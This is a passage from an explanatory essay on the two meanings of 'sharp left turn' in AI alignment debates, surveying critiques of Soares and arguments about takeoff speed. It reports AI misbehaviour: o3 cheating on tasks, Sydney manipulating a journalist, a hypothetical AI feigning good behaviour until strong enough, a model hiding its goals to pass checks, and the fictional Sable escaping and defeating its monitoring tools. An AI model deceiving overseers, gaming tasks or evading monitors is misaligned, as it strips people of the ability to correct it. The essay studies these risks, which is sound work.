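None of these definitions requires a sudden jump. They differ on whether alignment has to fail for a turn to have happened, and if so, how it has to fail.

The early clarifications also got much less attention than the original, judging by votes on LessWrong, which are only a rough guide to how many people read something. Soares's post has 281 points, Jermyn's has 45 and Leong's question has 14. Byrnes's review has 227, but he published it more than two and a half years after the original, when the jump meaning was well established.

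The metaphor's influence is harder to judge. "Sharp left turn" is vivid, and none of its three words suggests alignment, so people who know only the phrase are likely to imagine something sudden, as Burget said he did. But Leong had read the post and also took it to describe something fast, so the metaphor can't be the whole explanation.

The reviewer who thought people had missed the mechanism could only guess why. The problem might be hard to explain to people who have little feel for optimization, nobody might have put enough work into explaining it, or the post might not have been well written for LessWrong's readers. Soares was unhappy with the post, which gives some support to the last two guesses. The reviewer also wondered whether Soares had deliberately held something back in the post, but there is no evidence for that.

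Blaming the confusion on Soares's silence is also conjecture. If he had answered, he might have told people that alignment was essential to the term, or equally that the turn would be fast, since he had used the word "rapidly" himself.

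## Which version did the critics refute?

The most prominent critique of the sharp left turn was Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won first prize in a contest on views about AI held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Pope knew Soares's original claim, wrote about alignment at length, and later corrected one of his own critics for leaving it out. Readers of Soares's post might still suspect that Pope refuted a claim Soares never made, because the essay's first section seems to use the term to mean a sudden jump in capability. That section, which asks whether human evolution implies a sharp left turn from AIs, begins with "the sharp left turn in AI capabilities" and describes a fear that those capabilities will explode as human civilization did.

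### A billion lessons lost at death

Soares had cited human evolution partly because humans left the other animals behind so abruptly. Pope attributes the abruptness to culture. Every animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Its species keeps only a slight change in the mix of genes, because some animals left more offspring than others. Humans partly escaped this loss when culture began to pass some of each generation's knowledge to the next.

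Pope estimates the size of this effect. If a brain makes just two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

On this account, brains didn't have to improve suddenly. They could get bigger and more efficient at a steady rate for a very long time with little visible progress, because most of what each generation learned was lost. Progress became vastly faster once culture preserved most of that learning, and a species can make that gain only once.

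Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable waste to stop. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas evolution in effect trained millions of small ones and deleted each one. Developers usually train a new model from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest, so recovering everything they learned would add little.

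Pope argues that developers could repeat the human surge only by building a learning process whose objective doesn't mention human values, giving it billions of times as much optimization power as the process that trains it, and letting it run unsupervised. He compares this to using landmines as hubcaps. Researchers have tried putting one learning process inside another, but in his example the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner process.

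He concludes that once people understand why human capabilities surged and see that the cause is missing from AI, they have no reason to cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop.

Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, and he describes two routes to one. AIs might contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. Or they might seek out training data that gives them useful new skills. For example, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering could gather and analyze biological data much faster than human scientists can. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human surge, and easier to manage because developers can already experiment with small versions of them.

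### Is the human case evidence?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in October 2023, after Pope had won the prize. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he accepted some of the differences between evolution and AI training but thought Pope's conditions were much too strict. In his view, a learning process inside an AI would only have to be strong enough that the outer process couldn't control it, which wouldn't require a billionfold advantage.

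Mowshowitz also thought Pope's two routes closely resembled culture. He compared AIs that improve AI to humans working out how to teach other humans, and AIs that seek out training data to adults preparing lessons for children. If an AI could do a human researcher's job at machine speed and in many copies, he saw no reason progress wouldn't accelerate by orders of magnitude.

He then asked readers to imagine a different history, in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. Everyone would find that history reassuring about AI, he argued, so our actual history must be at least somewhat worrying.

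Pope answered this argument with probabilities. Let *G* be the hypothesis that something general about optimization causes sharp left turns, and *E* the fact that humans took one. By Bayes' rule:

odds of *G* after learning *E* = odds of *G* before × *P*(*E* | *G*) / *P*(*E* | not *G*)

As Pope reads him, Soares thinks a human sharp left turn was almost certain if *G* is true and almost impossible otherwise, which makes *E* very strong evidence for *G*. Pope thinks it was almost certain either way, because the loss of what each animal had learned when it died is enough to explain it. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so *E* is not evidence for or against *G*.

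Suppose you start out 20 percent confident in *G*, and that *G* would have made the human surge certain. The table shows how confident you should be in *G* after taking the surge into account.

| Chance of the human surge if *G* is false | Confidence in *G* afterward |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 71 percent |
| 80 percent | 24 percent |
| 100 percent | 20 percent |

Pope considered Mowshowitz's alternative history close to impossible, which puts him near the bottom row. Mowshowitz agreed that the human case would add nothing if the surge was bound to happen anyway, but he wasn't convinced that it was. They therefore disagree about how well Pope's account explains human history.

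They also discovered that they were using "sharp left turn" differently. Mowshowitz had compared a takeoff lasting a few years with the decades of the information age and the centuries of industrial civilization, and said, "That seems like a sharp enough left turn to me." Pope objected that a sharp left turn is more than a fast takeoff, because it combines a sudden increase in generality with the breakdown of existing alignment. Mowshowitz explained that he expected such a takeoff to be enough to break alignment. He also thought that humans, individually and in groups, constantly take sharp left turns, and admitted that this might not be the standard usage.

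Pope's definition was closer to Soares's than his opponent's was, even though Pope seemed to be attacking the jump meaning. However, Pope's definition requires suddenness, which Soares's original claim does not.

### What did culture change?

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, rejected Pope's history. Animals pass on what they have learned in many ways, including teaching, imitation, and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. Mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain. Kulveit found it suspicious that so much machinery for imitation would evolve while an enormous gain from passing on knowledge went unused.

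He suggested that the important event may have been the start of cultural evolution, when ideas began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. To show how this could be sudden, he imagined a world in which any ancestor who repeats the right 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. A species could be able to remember far more than 128 bits and still gain nothing until somebody found the right string.

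A commenter answered that without symbolic language, none of these animal channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. This weakens the argument from mirror neurons, since copying a movement conveys far less than explaining how something works. But Kulveit replied that language is the kind of invention that could arrive discontinuously. His main point was that nobody understands the origin of culture well enough to rule out a discontinuity, and Pope's conclusion depends on understanding it.

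Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He preferred to compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime, and the genome with the code that developers write. But he thought Pope had explained only how humans pass ideas on. Because humans and language models both transmit ideas far better than other animals, Pope inferred that AI had already made this gain. Byrnes replied that autonomous learning also requires selection and accumulation, and that public models didn't yet have all three. An AI that can only pass ideas on can keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, but it can't go far beyond it on its own.

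They also disagreed about what limits discovery. Pope expected an AI to struggle to master a new field without gathering new data from it. Byrnes argued that science needs experiments but that good judgment drives and directs it, since some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. Often the data is already in published papers, but nobody has analyzed it well.

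If Byrnes is right, AI could still undergo a large change that Pope's argument doesn't cover. A sudden jump in capability would then remain possible, but this wouldn't show that one will happen.

### If Pope is right about the surge

If Pope is right that the human surge came from a bottleneck that AI doesn't have, Soares can't use the "sharply kinked" curves of human capability to support a jump. They were his best historical evidence, so he would need another reason to expect one AI to pull far ahead.

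The original claim would not be refuted, though there would be less evidence for it. Case B above involves no surge, and Soares's attractor-well argument doesn't depend on how quickly human culture developed.

Pope raises one objection that applies however fast AI abilities grow. He argues that human abilities became so broad because science kept extending the "training data" people learn from, so human history gives no reason to expect AI to become general suddenly without new data. The original claim requires abilities to extend far beyond training. If they extend only as far as the training data, developers might be able to extend alignment training to match. Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson from human history, that if humans became general through accumulated learning, AIs probably can too.

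Pope also argues against the alignment half. Soares treats modern humans as a system that behaved well in its old environment and badly in a new one. Pope replies that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. People in cities have learned from different experiences since birth, rather than growing up on the savanna and then moving to a place with ice cream and contraceptives, so it isn't surprising that they want different things. Mowshowitz didn't find this comforting, because developers will also train new systems on new data with new methods, and those systems' goals will depend on the details.

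Pope then lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. For instance, he expects training on human ratings to keep working when developers adopt a better rule for matching the amount of training data to a model's size. He allows for problems that ordinary engineering can fix. He makes an exception for methods that read a network's internal structure, since these may have to change with the network.

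Pope's list of advances is evidence more about the techniques that the DeepMind team had predicted would fail than about whether one system's goals extend to new situations. Many of the advances made training cheaper or more stable, and none turned a narrow system into one that could reshape the world. One commenter agreed that such changes wouldn't break alignment but thought larger ones might. Another said that more capable systems had generally been easier to work with, and a third pointed out that this would stop being true of a system that was scheming. Soares had expected good results before the turn, so the list is only weak evidence against his view.

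Pope was more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because data shapes a model's values more than the network's design does, and repeated refinement could move those values away from human-compatible ones. He still thought the risk was manageable. When Mowshowitz read these sections as a general case that alignment is easy, Pope replied that he had argued only that neither of his two routes to fast takeoff would by itself cause misalignment.

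### Was humanity a failure of alignment?

Pope wanted people to stop drawing lessons from human evolution, but Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, drew an optimistic one. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argued that humans are an enormous success by the measure of natural selection, which he took to be roughly the number of copies of our genes. There are about 8 billion humans and between 100,000 and 300,000 chimpanzees, so humans outnumber them by a factor of roughly 27,000 to 80,000.

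Cannell thought Soares criticized one detail of the design, that people don't consciously calculate their fitness, and ignored the result. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, Cannell would expect archaeologists to find the ruins of other clever species that died out, such as cities built by the ancestors of elephants. A commenter pointed out that the absence of ruins might only mean such intelligence rarely evolves.

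Cannell says the sharp left turn led to a "runaway alignment success". That would be a contradiction under the original claim, but it makes sense if the turn is just the rise in capability. He accepts that humans made a jump but denies that a gap opened, as in case A.

The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre replied that natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes with a large number of copies. A gene could slightly help its carriers reproduce while each copy in the population makes every member of the species reproduce a little less. Such a gene will spread through the whole species even if the species dies out. By this standard, most people do badly, since they could have many more children than they do, often know it, and choose not to.

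Another reader also found this standard strange. A gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it.

TekhneMakre and Cannell continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre pointed out that few men are eager to donate sperm and that many people who could raise children take care not to conceive. Cannell considered this irrelevant because in every species many individuals fail to reproduce. He judged alignment by the population as a whole, which he held can be well aligned even if almost none of its members are.

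Cannell then conceded that his analogy breaks down if the first AI to pass some threshold is likely to take over the world suddenly. The human equivalent would be one medieval person seizing the world by magic. He put the chance that such a world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness at between 50 and 90 percent, and acknowledged that similar odds for AI would mean a high risk of catastrophe. His argument against the gap therefore relies partly on there being many AIs, none of which suddenly gets far ahead.

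TekhneMakre also changed position, deciding that it makes little sense to say evolution has a goal that humans could be misaligned with. Kaj Sotala had objected on similar grounds in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He argued that natural selection favors different traits in different environments, whereas developers training an AI to classify pictures would keep rewarding the same thing. If the comparison with evolution holds at all, he concluded, AIs should be much more likely than animals to do what they were selected for. One reader accepted Sotala's biology but not his conclusion, arguing that the objective often shifts in AI training too, particularly when several AIs learn together, and that a system can acquire the wrong goals whether or not the objective shifts.

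Katja Grace, an AI researcher, widened the standard further. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), she suggested that selection in the broadest sense favors whatever tends to exist, whether genes, ideas or rocks at the bottom of a mountain. She thought humans might spread across galaxies and last a very long time, and found it remarkable that urges suited to the world of 200,000 BC could still be leading to that outcome. She also saw a large chance that humanity would destroy itself first.

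The writer Gwern Branwen objected that natural selection doesn't aim at a group's survival, since it favors individuals whose share of the group is growing even if they are driving the group to extinction. Another objection applies even if Grace's standard is right. Survival and expansion are convergent instrumental goals, meaning they help achieve almost any other goal, so humans would probably pursue them whatever selection had made them want. An AI with goals its developers never intended would have the same reasons to survive and spread. The human example would then suggest that AIs will be good at surviving, but not that they will have the goals their developers intended.

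Soares had addressed a milder version of the same optimism in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). People care about children, and someone might think that is close enough to what selection favored. He asked readers how they would feel about being killed so that something could use their atoms to maximize genetic fitness. Someone who shared that goal would be delighted. Soares said he would accept such an offer to serve his own considered values, but certainly not to maximize genetic fitness.

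The argument keeps repeating because evolution has no goal, and people can assign it one that makes humans a success or a failure. Byrnes shows this with Ev, his imaginary designer of humans. If humans replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, Ev might be pleased or horrified, depending on whether she had cared about DNA in particular. She would have designed the same humans in either case, so we can't tell from human history which she wanted.

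Human evolution is still a limited warning that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that want another. Cannell resisted this too, saying that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted reproductive fitness as explicitly as anyone could at the time. But a commenter replied that a goal close to the intended one may diverge from it once an AI can invent exotic technology and reshape the world. This is essentially Soares's claim again, and we can't settle whether it is true by asking if humans count as a success by some measure today.

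### Is judging easier than doing?

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that the reverse of the original claim is likely true, without relying on evolution. He began with a remark in a paper about training language models on human feedback. In this kind of training, one model writes answers and another, called a reward model, scores them. The researchers conjectured that the reward model usually generalizes better than the model that writes the answers. Millidge took this as a sign that judging outcomes is easier than producing them, and he thought alignment depends mostly on judging.

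He had several reasons. A reward model is often a small addition to a large language model, yet it works well with little training effort. Language models also seem to judge ethical questions about as well as people do, because they are trained on so much text about what people value. In mathematics, checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. He argued that adults are similar, because most of their troubles come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it, and very few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.

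Millidge also saw an asymmetry in how AI systems can handle uncertainty. An AI that doesn't know whether an outcome would be good can assume it would be bad, usually without harm. But it can't cure a disease by assuming that every unfamiliar treatment fails. To become more capable, it has to explore and take some risks.

In his summary of the opposing view, AIs "rapidly improve" themselves, so the summary includes both speed and recursive self-improvement. But his arguments don't depend on either. If judgment extends further than skill, it should do so whether skill takes a month or ten years to improve, so he is arguing against the claim that skill extends further than judgment.

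Byrnes gives a good example of why this is plausible. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. If people can give an AI their preferences at all, those preferences already cover many things that nobody can do yet.

Millidge concludes that AIs are increasingly likely to be able to understand human values as they become more capable. Soares could agree, because he was worried that an AI would understand those values without adopting them. Millidge's argument also bears on adoption, since developers can use a good judge of those values to train an AI's behavior. But he admits that he doesn't completely understand how to instill values in an agent that acts partly on trained habit. He also warns that a powerful model trained to get high scores from a weaker judge may find answers that the judge scores too highly.

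*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* responds that training favors simple solutions, which helps a system that acts intelligently in training to keep doing so elsewhere, but doesn't help aligned behavior to the same extent. On this view, the main problem isn't that an AI will be confused about what its supervisors want. Early experiments on how alignment training generalizes have had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the same final alignment training can lead to different values depending on the text a model was trained on beforehand. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effect of training on similar text faded in situations less like those in training.

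Other readers doubted that judging work is always easier than doing it. A program is often easier to write than to prove safe from hackers. The comparison with proofs also holds only if the judge can see everything relevant, but someone who evaluates a plan to reshape the economy has to predict its consequences, which may be as hard as making the plan.

Byrnes gives an example that counts against Millidge's claim about adults. Some scientists study dangerous viruses in ways that he thinks carry a risk of lab leaks far greater than the benefits justify. Governments often pay for this work, so it isn't something everyone opposes but nobody knows how to stop. An AI that adopted those governments' preferences would help with the research. To object, it would need better judgment than the people it learned from, and Millidge doesn't explain where it would get that.

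Byrnes thinks the two sides are partly imagining different systems. If humans check each step and say what they want as new options appear, an AI's grasp of their preferences may be enough. If the AI makes a long series of discoveries on its own, each one can change how it understands its goals and what it can do about them. Millidge's argument is much stronger for the first case, which is how people mostly used AI when he wrote. It may also hold for the second, but he would have to show that an AI both has good judgment and keeps acting on it.

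### The targets compared

Of these critics, only Pope argues against both the jump and the gap, so he appears twice in the table. The last column gives the main worry that would remain if the critic were right.

| Critique | Jump | Gap | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope on the human surge | Yes | Indirectly, by removing evidence | Fast takeoff by other routes; a gap that opens gradually |
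| Pope on alignment training | No | Yes | Failure after a much larger advance than those he lists |
| Cannell | No; he accepts that humans made one | Yes | Sudden takeover by a single AI |
| Sotala | No | Yes, by weakening the analogy | Arguments for a gap that don't use evolution |
| Grace | No | Yes, if the goal is survival | AIs that survive and spread but ignore their developers |
| Millidge | No | Yes | An AI that understands human values and doesn't act on them |

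## What did the two meanings do to arguments about takeoff speed?

People were arguing about takeoff speed long before Soares wrote about a sharp left turn. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins with a 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson thought AI would arrive gradually, as farming and industry did, with each invention making the next one easier over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change.

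Christiano later became the best-known defender of gradual change, but his views are closer to Yudkowsky's than Hanson's were. Like Yudkowsky, he expects AI to transform the world quickly, though along a steep but continuous curve. Yudkowsky expects something like a phase transition around the time AI reaches human level. Much of the debate has been about whether takeoff will last two years or two months, a small difference compared with the centuries Hanson expected.

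They also read human evolution differently. According to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, if someone bred monkeys by always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress toward a technological civilization, Christiano would expect their progress to be much more continuous than ours was. Natural selection wasn't aiming for such a civilization, so it could miss a huge gain for a long time, whereas AI companies are looking for such gains and should find them in small steps.

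Christiano has never been certain that takeoff will be gradual. Rob Bensinger (2025) recalls in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Christiano gave a hard (sudden) takeoff a 30 percent chance in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said he might move to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he did.

Arguments about takeoff speed are about how capability rises. People on either side could accept or reject Soares's claim that alignment will generalize less far than capability. But once "sharp left turn" could mean either a jump in capability or a gap between how far capability and alignment generalize, it became easy to use evidence about one to settle a question about the other.

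### From smooth progress to fixable alignment

One such argument is that because AI progress has been smooth, there will be no sharp left turn, and developers can therefore fix alignment problems one at a time as they appear.

Some arguments about takeoff speed hold that progress is smooth, so a sharp left turn is unlikely, so developers can probably keep AI aligned. The first step works if the term means a jump in capability, since smooth progress is decent evidence against a future jump, though trends do break. The second works if it means a gap between capability and alignment, since the absence of that gap is a good reason to expect that developers can keep AI aligned. Using the jump meaning throughout requires two more assumptions, that failures will show up while people can still correct them and that the corrections will carry over to the next system.

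A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* argues that without a sudden takeoff, no single AI release has to be perfectly aligned, because companies can fix its failures in the next version. This is roughly what happened after Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and produced jealous, angry messages when it failed. The commenter compares AI to genetically engineered humans who get a little smarter and healthier each time the technology improves. They would gradually acquire more wealth and responsibility, with no single day on which somebody built "the superhuman" and had to get it right.

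Earlier systems could also help align later ones. Bensinger quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who made this point in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Humans would first align an AI slightly weaker than an AGI, then work with that AI to align an AGI, and so on up to superintelligence.

Some arithmetic shows what this ladder requires. Suppose that one leap from today's AI to superintelligence would carry a 50 percent chance of alignment failing for good, and that developers instead take ten steps, with the same chance of failure at each.

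| Chance of failure at each step | Chance of failure somewhere in ten steps |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 percent | 40 percent |
| 6.7 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent |

Ten steps are safer than one leap only if each step carries a risk below about 6.7 percent. MacAskill could reasonably say that the risk would be far lower, because each AI resembles the last and the developers have more help every time. But the table also assumes that the steps are independent. A model that hides its goals may pass every later check, and in MacAskill's step-by-step scenario it would be helping to design those checks.

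Bensinger uses an analogy to explain why smooth growth might not help. A ruler feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed. Until then, every test of the general's loyalty takes place while he is too weak to win. He may be loyal, but the ruler knows less about him than the long record of good behavior suggests.

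Smooth progress can also look sudden. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten essay, imagines an AI whose IQ doubles every six months. Its IQ is 200, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best strategy is to behave well for a year. If it also hides how clever it is, people will see a slowdown and then a sudden leap.

Finally, trial and error requires somebody to make the corrections. Another commenter on Harms's post points out that several recent models, including OpenAI's o3, cheated blatantly on some of their tasks. The companies knew before release, couldn't fix the problem quickly enough, and released the models anyway. The cheating has since become less common. Trial and error worked here as the optimists say it does, but on a problem that nobody had to solve on the first try.

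Smooth progress still helps. One commenter on *The problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, thought that a three-year window with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely, so someone who had put the chance at 60 percent would lower it to 20 percent. That is a large reduction, but it is far from enough to conclude that developers will fix alignment as they go.

### From a jump in capability to a sharp left turn

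People make the opposite mistake when a new model does much better than the trend predicted and they say that a sharp left turn has happened. This is true by definition if the term just means a jump in capability. Under the original claim, the model's good behavior would also have to lag behind its abilities in situations outside its training.

Using "sharp left turn" to mean only a jump in capability, without the failure of alignment, can make people too worried or too relaxed. They may take a jump as a sign that alignment has already failed. Or they may see that the model still behaves well and decide that Soares was wrong, because alignment survived a sharp left turn.

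OpenAI's o3 was strikingly better than earlier models at some new tasks, and it also cheated, but these two facts together don't amount to what Soares predicted. Developers train models like o3 heavily on programming problems, and much of the cheating happened in programming. The bad behavior therefore appeared close to the training distribution rather than far outside it, and training may simply have rewarded it.

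No study appears to have measured how often either mistake has changed anyone's view of takeoff. The evidence consists of individual exchanges, mostly between people who knew the subject well and were better able than most to notice an ambiguity.

### Under the July sequel

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with Yudkowsky before the term "sharp left turn" existed, so their disagreement didn't start with a misunderstanding of it. In correspondence with Yudkowsky in November 2021, seven months before the June post, Shah wrote that he expected AI's shallow heuristics to become less shallow gradually. He thought Yudkowsky expected "a sharper qualitative change" between a collection of heuristics and a system that really plans.

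Shah returned to the subject in the comments on Soares's July 2022 sequel. He guessed that Soares believed capabilities have roughly one natural structure, which nearly any AGI will end up with. On this view, an AI would at some point go from being muddled in everything to having clean capabilities but still muddled alignment. Shah called this point the sharp left turn, so his version included alignment as well as capability.

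He thought it unlikely and said his research was meant for the worlds he did expect. He agreed that most of his approaches wouldn't help much if it happened. He disagreed with Soares about whether intelligence has a single natural structure, and he suspected that stronger oversight could change the structure an AI ends up with. He said he was worried too, and he didn't argue that smooth progress makes alignment easy.

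Later in the same comment, though, Shah wrote of a sharp left turn "leading to" alignment failures, as if they were a consequence of the turn instead of part of it. This did no harm, because he had already explained what he meant. But someone who saw only his statement that "the sharp left turn is unlikely" could easily read it as a forecast of how fast capability will rise.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, gave Soares's view a probability of about 20 percent. He thought people probably had more leeway than Soares believed, because he was unsure how far past human level a turn would come. The capability level at which a turn comes could be the same in a fast takeoff or a slow one.

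Christiano responded to Soares's suggestion that an AI could gain abilities by means other than gradient descent by asking why alignment methods couldn't follow. He didn't argue, as might have been expected, that capability curves are smooth. Researchers at his organization, the Alignment Research Center, write down specific ways in which an AI's abilities might extend far beyond its training. For instance, it might reason through longer chains of logical deduction or keep learning by trial and error after its release. They then ask whether a proposed alignment method would generalize along with those abilities, which addresses the original claim directly.

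Christiano called Soares's description of the sharp left turn "too vague to be helpful" and hadn't found a case that looked fatal. He suspected that he understood MIRI's position better than almost anyone outside it, but he still couldn't tell what the argument was. John Wentworth objected that making a vague problem precise may be the hard part, in which case people who work only on precise problems will never reach it. Christiano replied that a real pattern should produce examples. He said that existing alignment strategies failed for more basic reasons, and that he knew of none that survived every concrete objection and then failed in a way that only "sharp left turn" could describe.

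The phrase did hinder Christiano, but not because it had two meanings. He knew which claim Soares was making and wanted to know what would happen inside the AI.

One reader who commented on the sequel used the phrase in yet another way. This reader expected AI to learn through "millions" of sharp left turns, one for each important thing the system discovers about the world. Each turn would almost certainly make the system more capable, and any of them could damage its alignment. This use keeps the idea of a gap between capability and alignment but drops the idea of a single dramatic event.

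### Leahy and Shah look for a definition

The clearest case of the term slowing people down is a December 2022 conversation between Shah and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They had agreed to discuss why Leahy was so much more pessimistic, and the sharp left turn seemed a good place to start. Shah asked Leahy to define it.

Leahy said he disliked the term because to him it suggested a deceptive AI turning on its makers, which he didn't consider the most important part, but he used it because it was the closest common name for what he had in mind. He explained that general problem-solving skills carry over to new tasks, but values don't naturally do so. Once an AI is capable enough to think of hooking everyone up to "super heroin", it may turn out to have learned a distorted version of what people wanted, even if it seemed safe while it was weak.

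Shah mostly agreed, and asked whether that was the full definition. "I was expecting something about 'sharpness'," he wrote. Leahy answered that sharpness was his next point. Leahy had begun with something close to Soares's original claim, while Shah expected the definition to include a sudden jump in capability.

After Leahy explained why he expected rapid change, Shah noted that most of what Leahy had said was compatible with a slow takeoff, and still couldn't tell what they disagreed about. Leahy added that he expected several turns rather than one, each coming when an AI became smart enough to gain an ability that would make it smarter still. He believed that humans had taken sharp left turns within the past 10,000 years and again within the past 150, citing how quickly people went from farming to space travel. On its own, that speed would show a jump in capability rather than a sharp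 left turn, but Leahy later argued that humans had also gone from mostly aligned with evolution's aims to very unaligned.

Once they had dealt with the definition, Shah and Leahy found that they also disagreed on substance. Shah thought it would take at least a year to get from an incoherent model to one coherent enough to end the world, and Leahy thought it would take less. Shah also wanted to know how well aligned an AI would be when humans could no longer manage it, since a sufficiently aligned system might keep itself aligned from then on. Leahy expected that point to come before AIs were even as coherent as people. Leahy put the chance of extinction or something similar at 90 percent, and Shah thought it less likely than not. A shared definition would have saved them some time, as it would have saved Burget and Byrnes, but their estimates would still have differed.

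### The argument over the 2025 book

The dispute about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was much the same, although hardly anyone in it used the phrase "sharp left turn". Reviewers argued about whether the book's case depends on a fast takeoff, using words such as "discontinuity", "gradual" and "FOOM", an old nickname for an intelligence explosion.

In *More Was Possible*, Collier comes closest to Soares's 2022 claim when she describes an older argument of Yudkowsky's. She writes that an AI that rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence undergoes "a sudden and extreme value shift", and that Soares still believed this as of 2022. She is probably thinking of the June post. If so, she has added self-improvement, which Soares said in a footnote he didn't mean. She has also changed what goes wrong, because Soares thought the AI's alignment would turn out to have been shallow all along,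 which doesn't require its values to shift. Harms couldn't remember Yudkowsky ever making the argument Collier described.

This may be an effect of the jump meaning, though the review came three years later and never uses the term. But MIRI was writing about rapid self-improvement long before 2022, so Collier could have got the idea from almost any of its older work.

When Harms objected that the book doesn't rely on an intelligence explosion, Collier conceded in the comments that her wording had been too extreme. But she still maintained that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. She cited Sable, the AI in the book's fictional scenario. Its makers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and by morning it has a workable plan to escape.

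Defenders of the book thought this was an ordinary step. One pointed out that the models after GPT-4 combined several large advances in about one generation, including outside tools, training on problems with checkable answers, and training data written by other AIs. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares based Sable's sixteen-hour run on o3. He wrote that steps of that size add up to fairly smooth curves if you look from far enough away.

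Another commenter offered Collier a better version of her objection. In the story, Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and also defeats the tools its makers use to monitor it. This is both a jump and a gap, as in Soares's story about OpenMind. The commenter then explained that the monitoring could fail without the jump, because an update might scramble the AI's reasoning just enough to break the tools without changing its abilities. Another example in the discussion was a humorless overseer who keeps an earnest model in line until the model learns to be sarcastic. The overseer can still read every word, but no longer knows what the model means.

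Collier's final position was more careful than the argument that smooth progress makes alignment fixable. She thinks gradual progress is a strong reason to believe that we *might* be fine, and that the book can't claim certain doom without ruling this out. She also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, because persuasion and biological engineering may depend more on slow experiments than on raw intelligence. These disagreements are about what AI could do and how much people could learn in time, so even a perfectly clear definition of the sharp left turn would have resolved almost none of them.

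MacAskill and Bensinger misunderstood each other. MacAskill had called it misguided to say that a gradual ramp-up to superintelligence has little or no value. Bensinger took him to mean that AI research done by AIs wouldn't speed up progress too much, and that companies should build superintelligence as fast as possible. MacAskill replied that he expects "massive acceleration" and considers it the key challenge. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one, and he puts the chance of much larger explosions at 10 to 20 percent. He had written elsewhere about the need to slow the process down. Bensinger seems to have taken "gradual" to mean slow and under control, when MacAskill meant something closer to continuous.

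People can evidently confuse smooth, slow and safe even without using Soares's metaphor. Zvi Mowshowitz complained about the same confusion in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought the progress people now call slow is still so fast that humanity effectively gets one shot at aligning a superintelligence, though with plenty of warning first. Like Harms, he wrote that continuous progress can still end in an intelligence explosion.

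Mowshowitz also quoted Jeffrey Ladish, who argued for step-by-step repair and stated its extra premise. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, which turned out to be quite wrong. Ladish reasoned that intermediate agents might therefore help with alignment research before anyone builds a strongly superhuman one. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a major source of hope but expected the period to last years, not decades.

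The philosopher Joe Carlsmith directly addressed how far alignment generalizes. He thinks developers have already produced good behavior that extends fairly well to situations at least somewhat outside training. He also complains that pessimists treat Sydney as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of similar incidents as evidence that it is easy.

Carlsmith accepts that future AIs may have quite alien motives, but he doesn't think an AI has to share human goals exactly if it reliably follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue. Image classifiers sort pictures in somewhat inhuman ways and can be fooled by images that wouldn't fool a person, yet they are reliable enough to be useful, even on pictures unlike their training images. Carlsmith expects Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the most important kind of generalization is different. He shares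 their alarm at the prospect of having to rely on such systems at all.

That argument doesn't depend on whether capability rises in a month or a decade. Speed matters more to another of Carlsmith's hopes, that alignment won't have become radically harder by the time AIs can do a great deal of useful safety research. Like Pope, he attacks the gap directly, and a reader who thought "sharp left turn" meant only a jump in capability might not realize he was discussing it.

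### The phrase in 2026

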